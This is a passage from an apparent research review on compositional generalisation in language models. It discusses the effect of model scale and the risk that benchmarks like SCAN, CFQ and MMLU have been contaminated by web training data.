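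Model size made a larger difference than written reasoning did. Without written reasoning, the Llama 3.1 models scored 24.9 per cent with 8 billion parameters, 68.4 per cent with 70 billion and 84.4 per cent with 405 billion. This fits the improvement with size that Qiu and colleagues had found for in-context learning.

### Whether the test is still new

It is hard to tell whether test combinations are really held out from a pretrained model. The SCAN, CFQ and COGS test sets and their answers have been public for years, and companies train language models on very large collections of web text. A model may therefore have been trained on the combinations that a split withholds, which researchers call contamination. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs of contamination.

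- *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched for traces of 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and flagged 13.8 per cent of them as contaminated. When the researchers reworded a sample of 100 questions to refer to things indirectly, the average accuracy of six models fell by 7.0 points. Rewording can also make a question harder, so not all of that drop need come from memorisation.
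- *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether models could guess missing parts of a question that its content doesn't reveal. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did so much more often on published benchmarks than on newly written questions.
- *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) found less cause for alarm. Most models scored below its threshold for high contamination, with a few suspicious exceptions, and the largest models tended to have the lowest scores.

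This evidence comes mainly from general benchmarks such as MMLU and doesn't show that any particular model has memorised SCAN. The least-to-most results are hard to explain by memorisation, because a model that had memorised SCAN's answers should have scored above 16.7 per cent with an ordinary prompt. That argument is weaker for CFQ, where ordinary prompting already scored 80.8 per cent. A safer test would use a new invented language for every trial, as MLC's episodes do, so that no earlier text could contain the answers.

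None of these studies gives a controlled score on held-out combinations for the strongest models of late 2026. The low scores of GPT-4o and o3-mini on spatial puzzles, or of PaLM on CFQ, do not predict how these models would perform, since both scale and the amount of reasoning have increased greatly. High scores on SCAN from newer models would not establish systematic generalisation either, unless researchers could rule out contamination.
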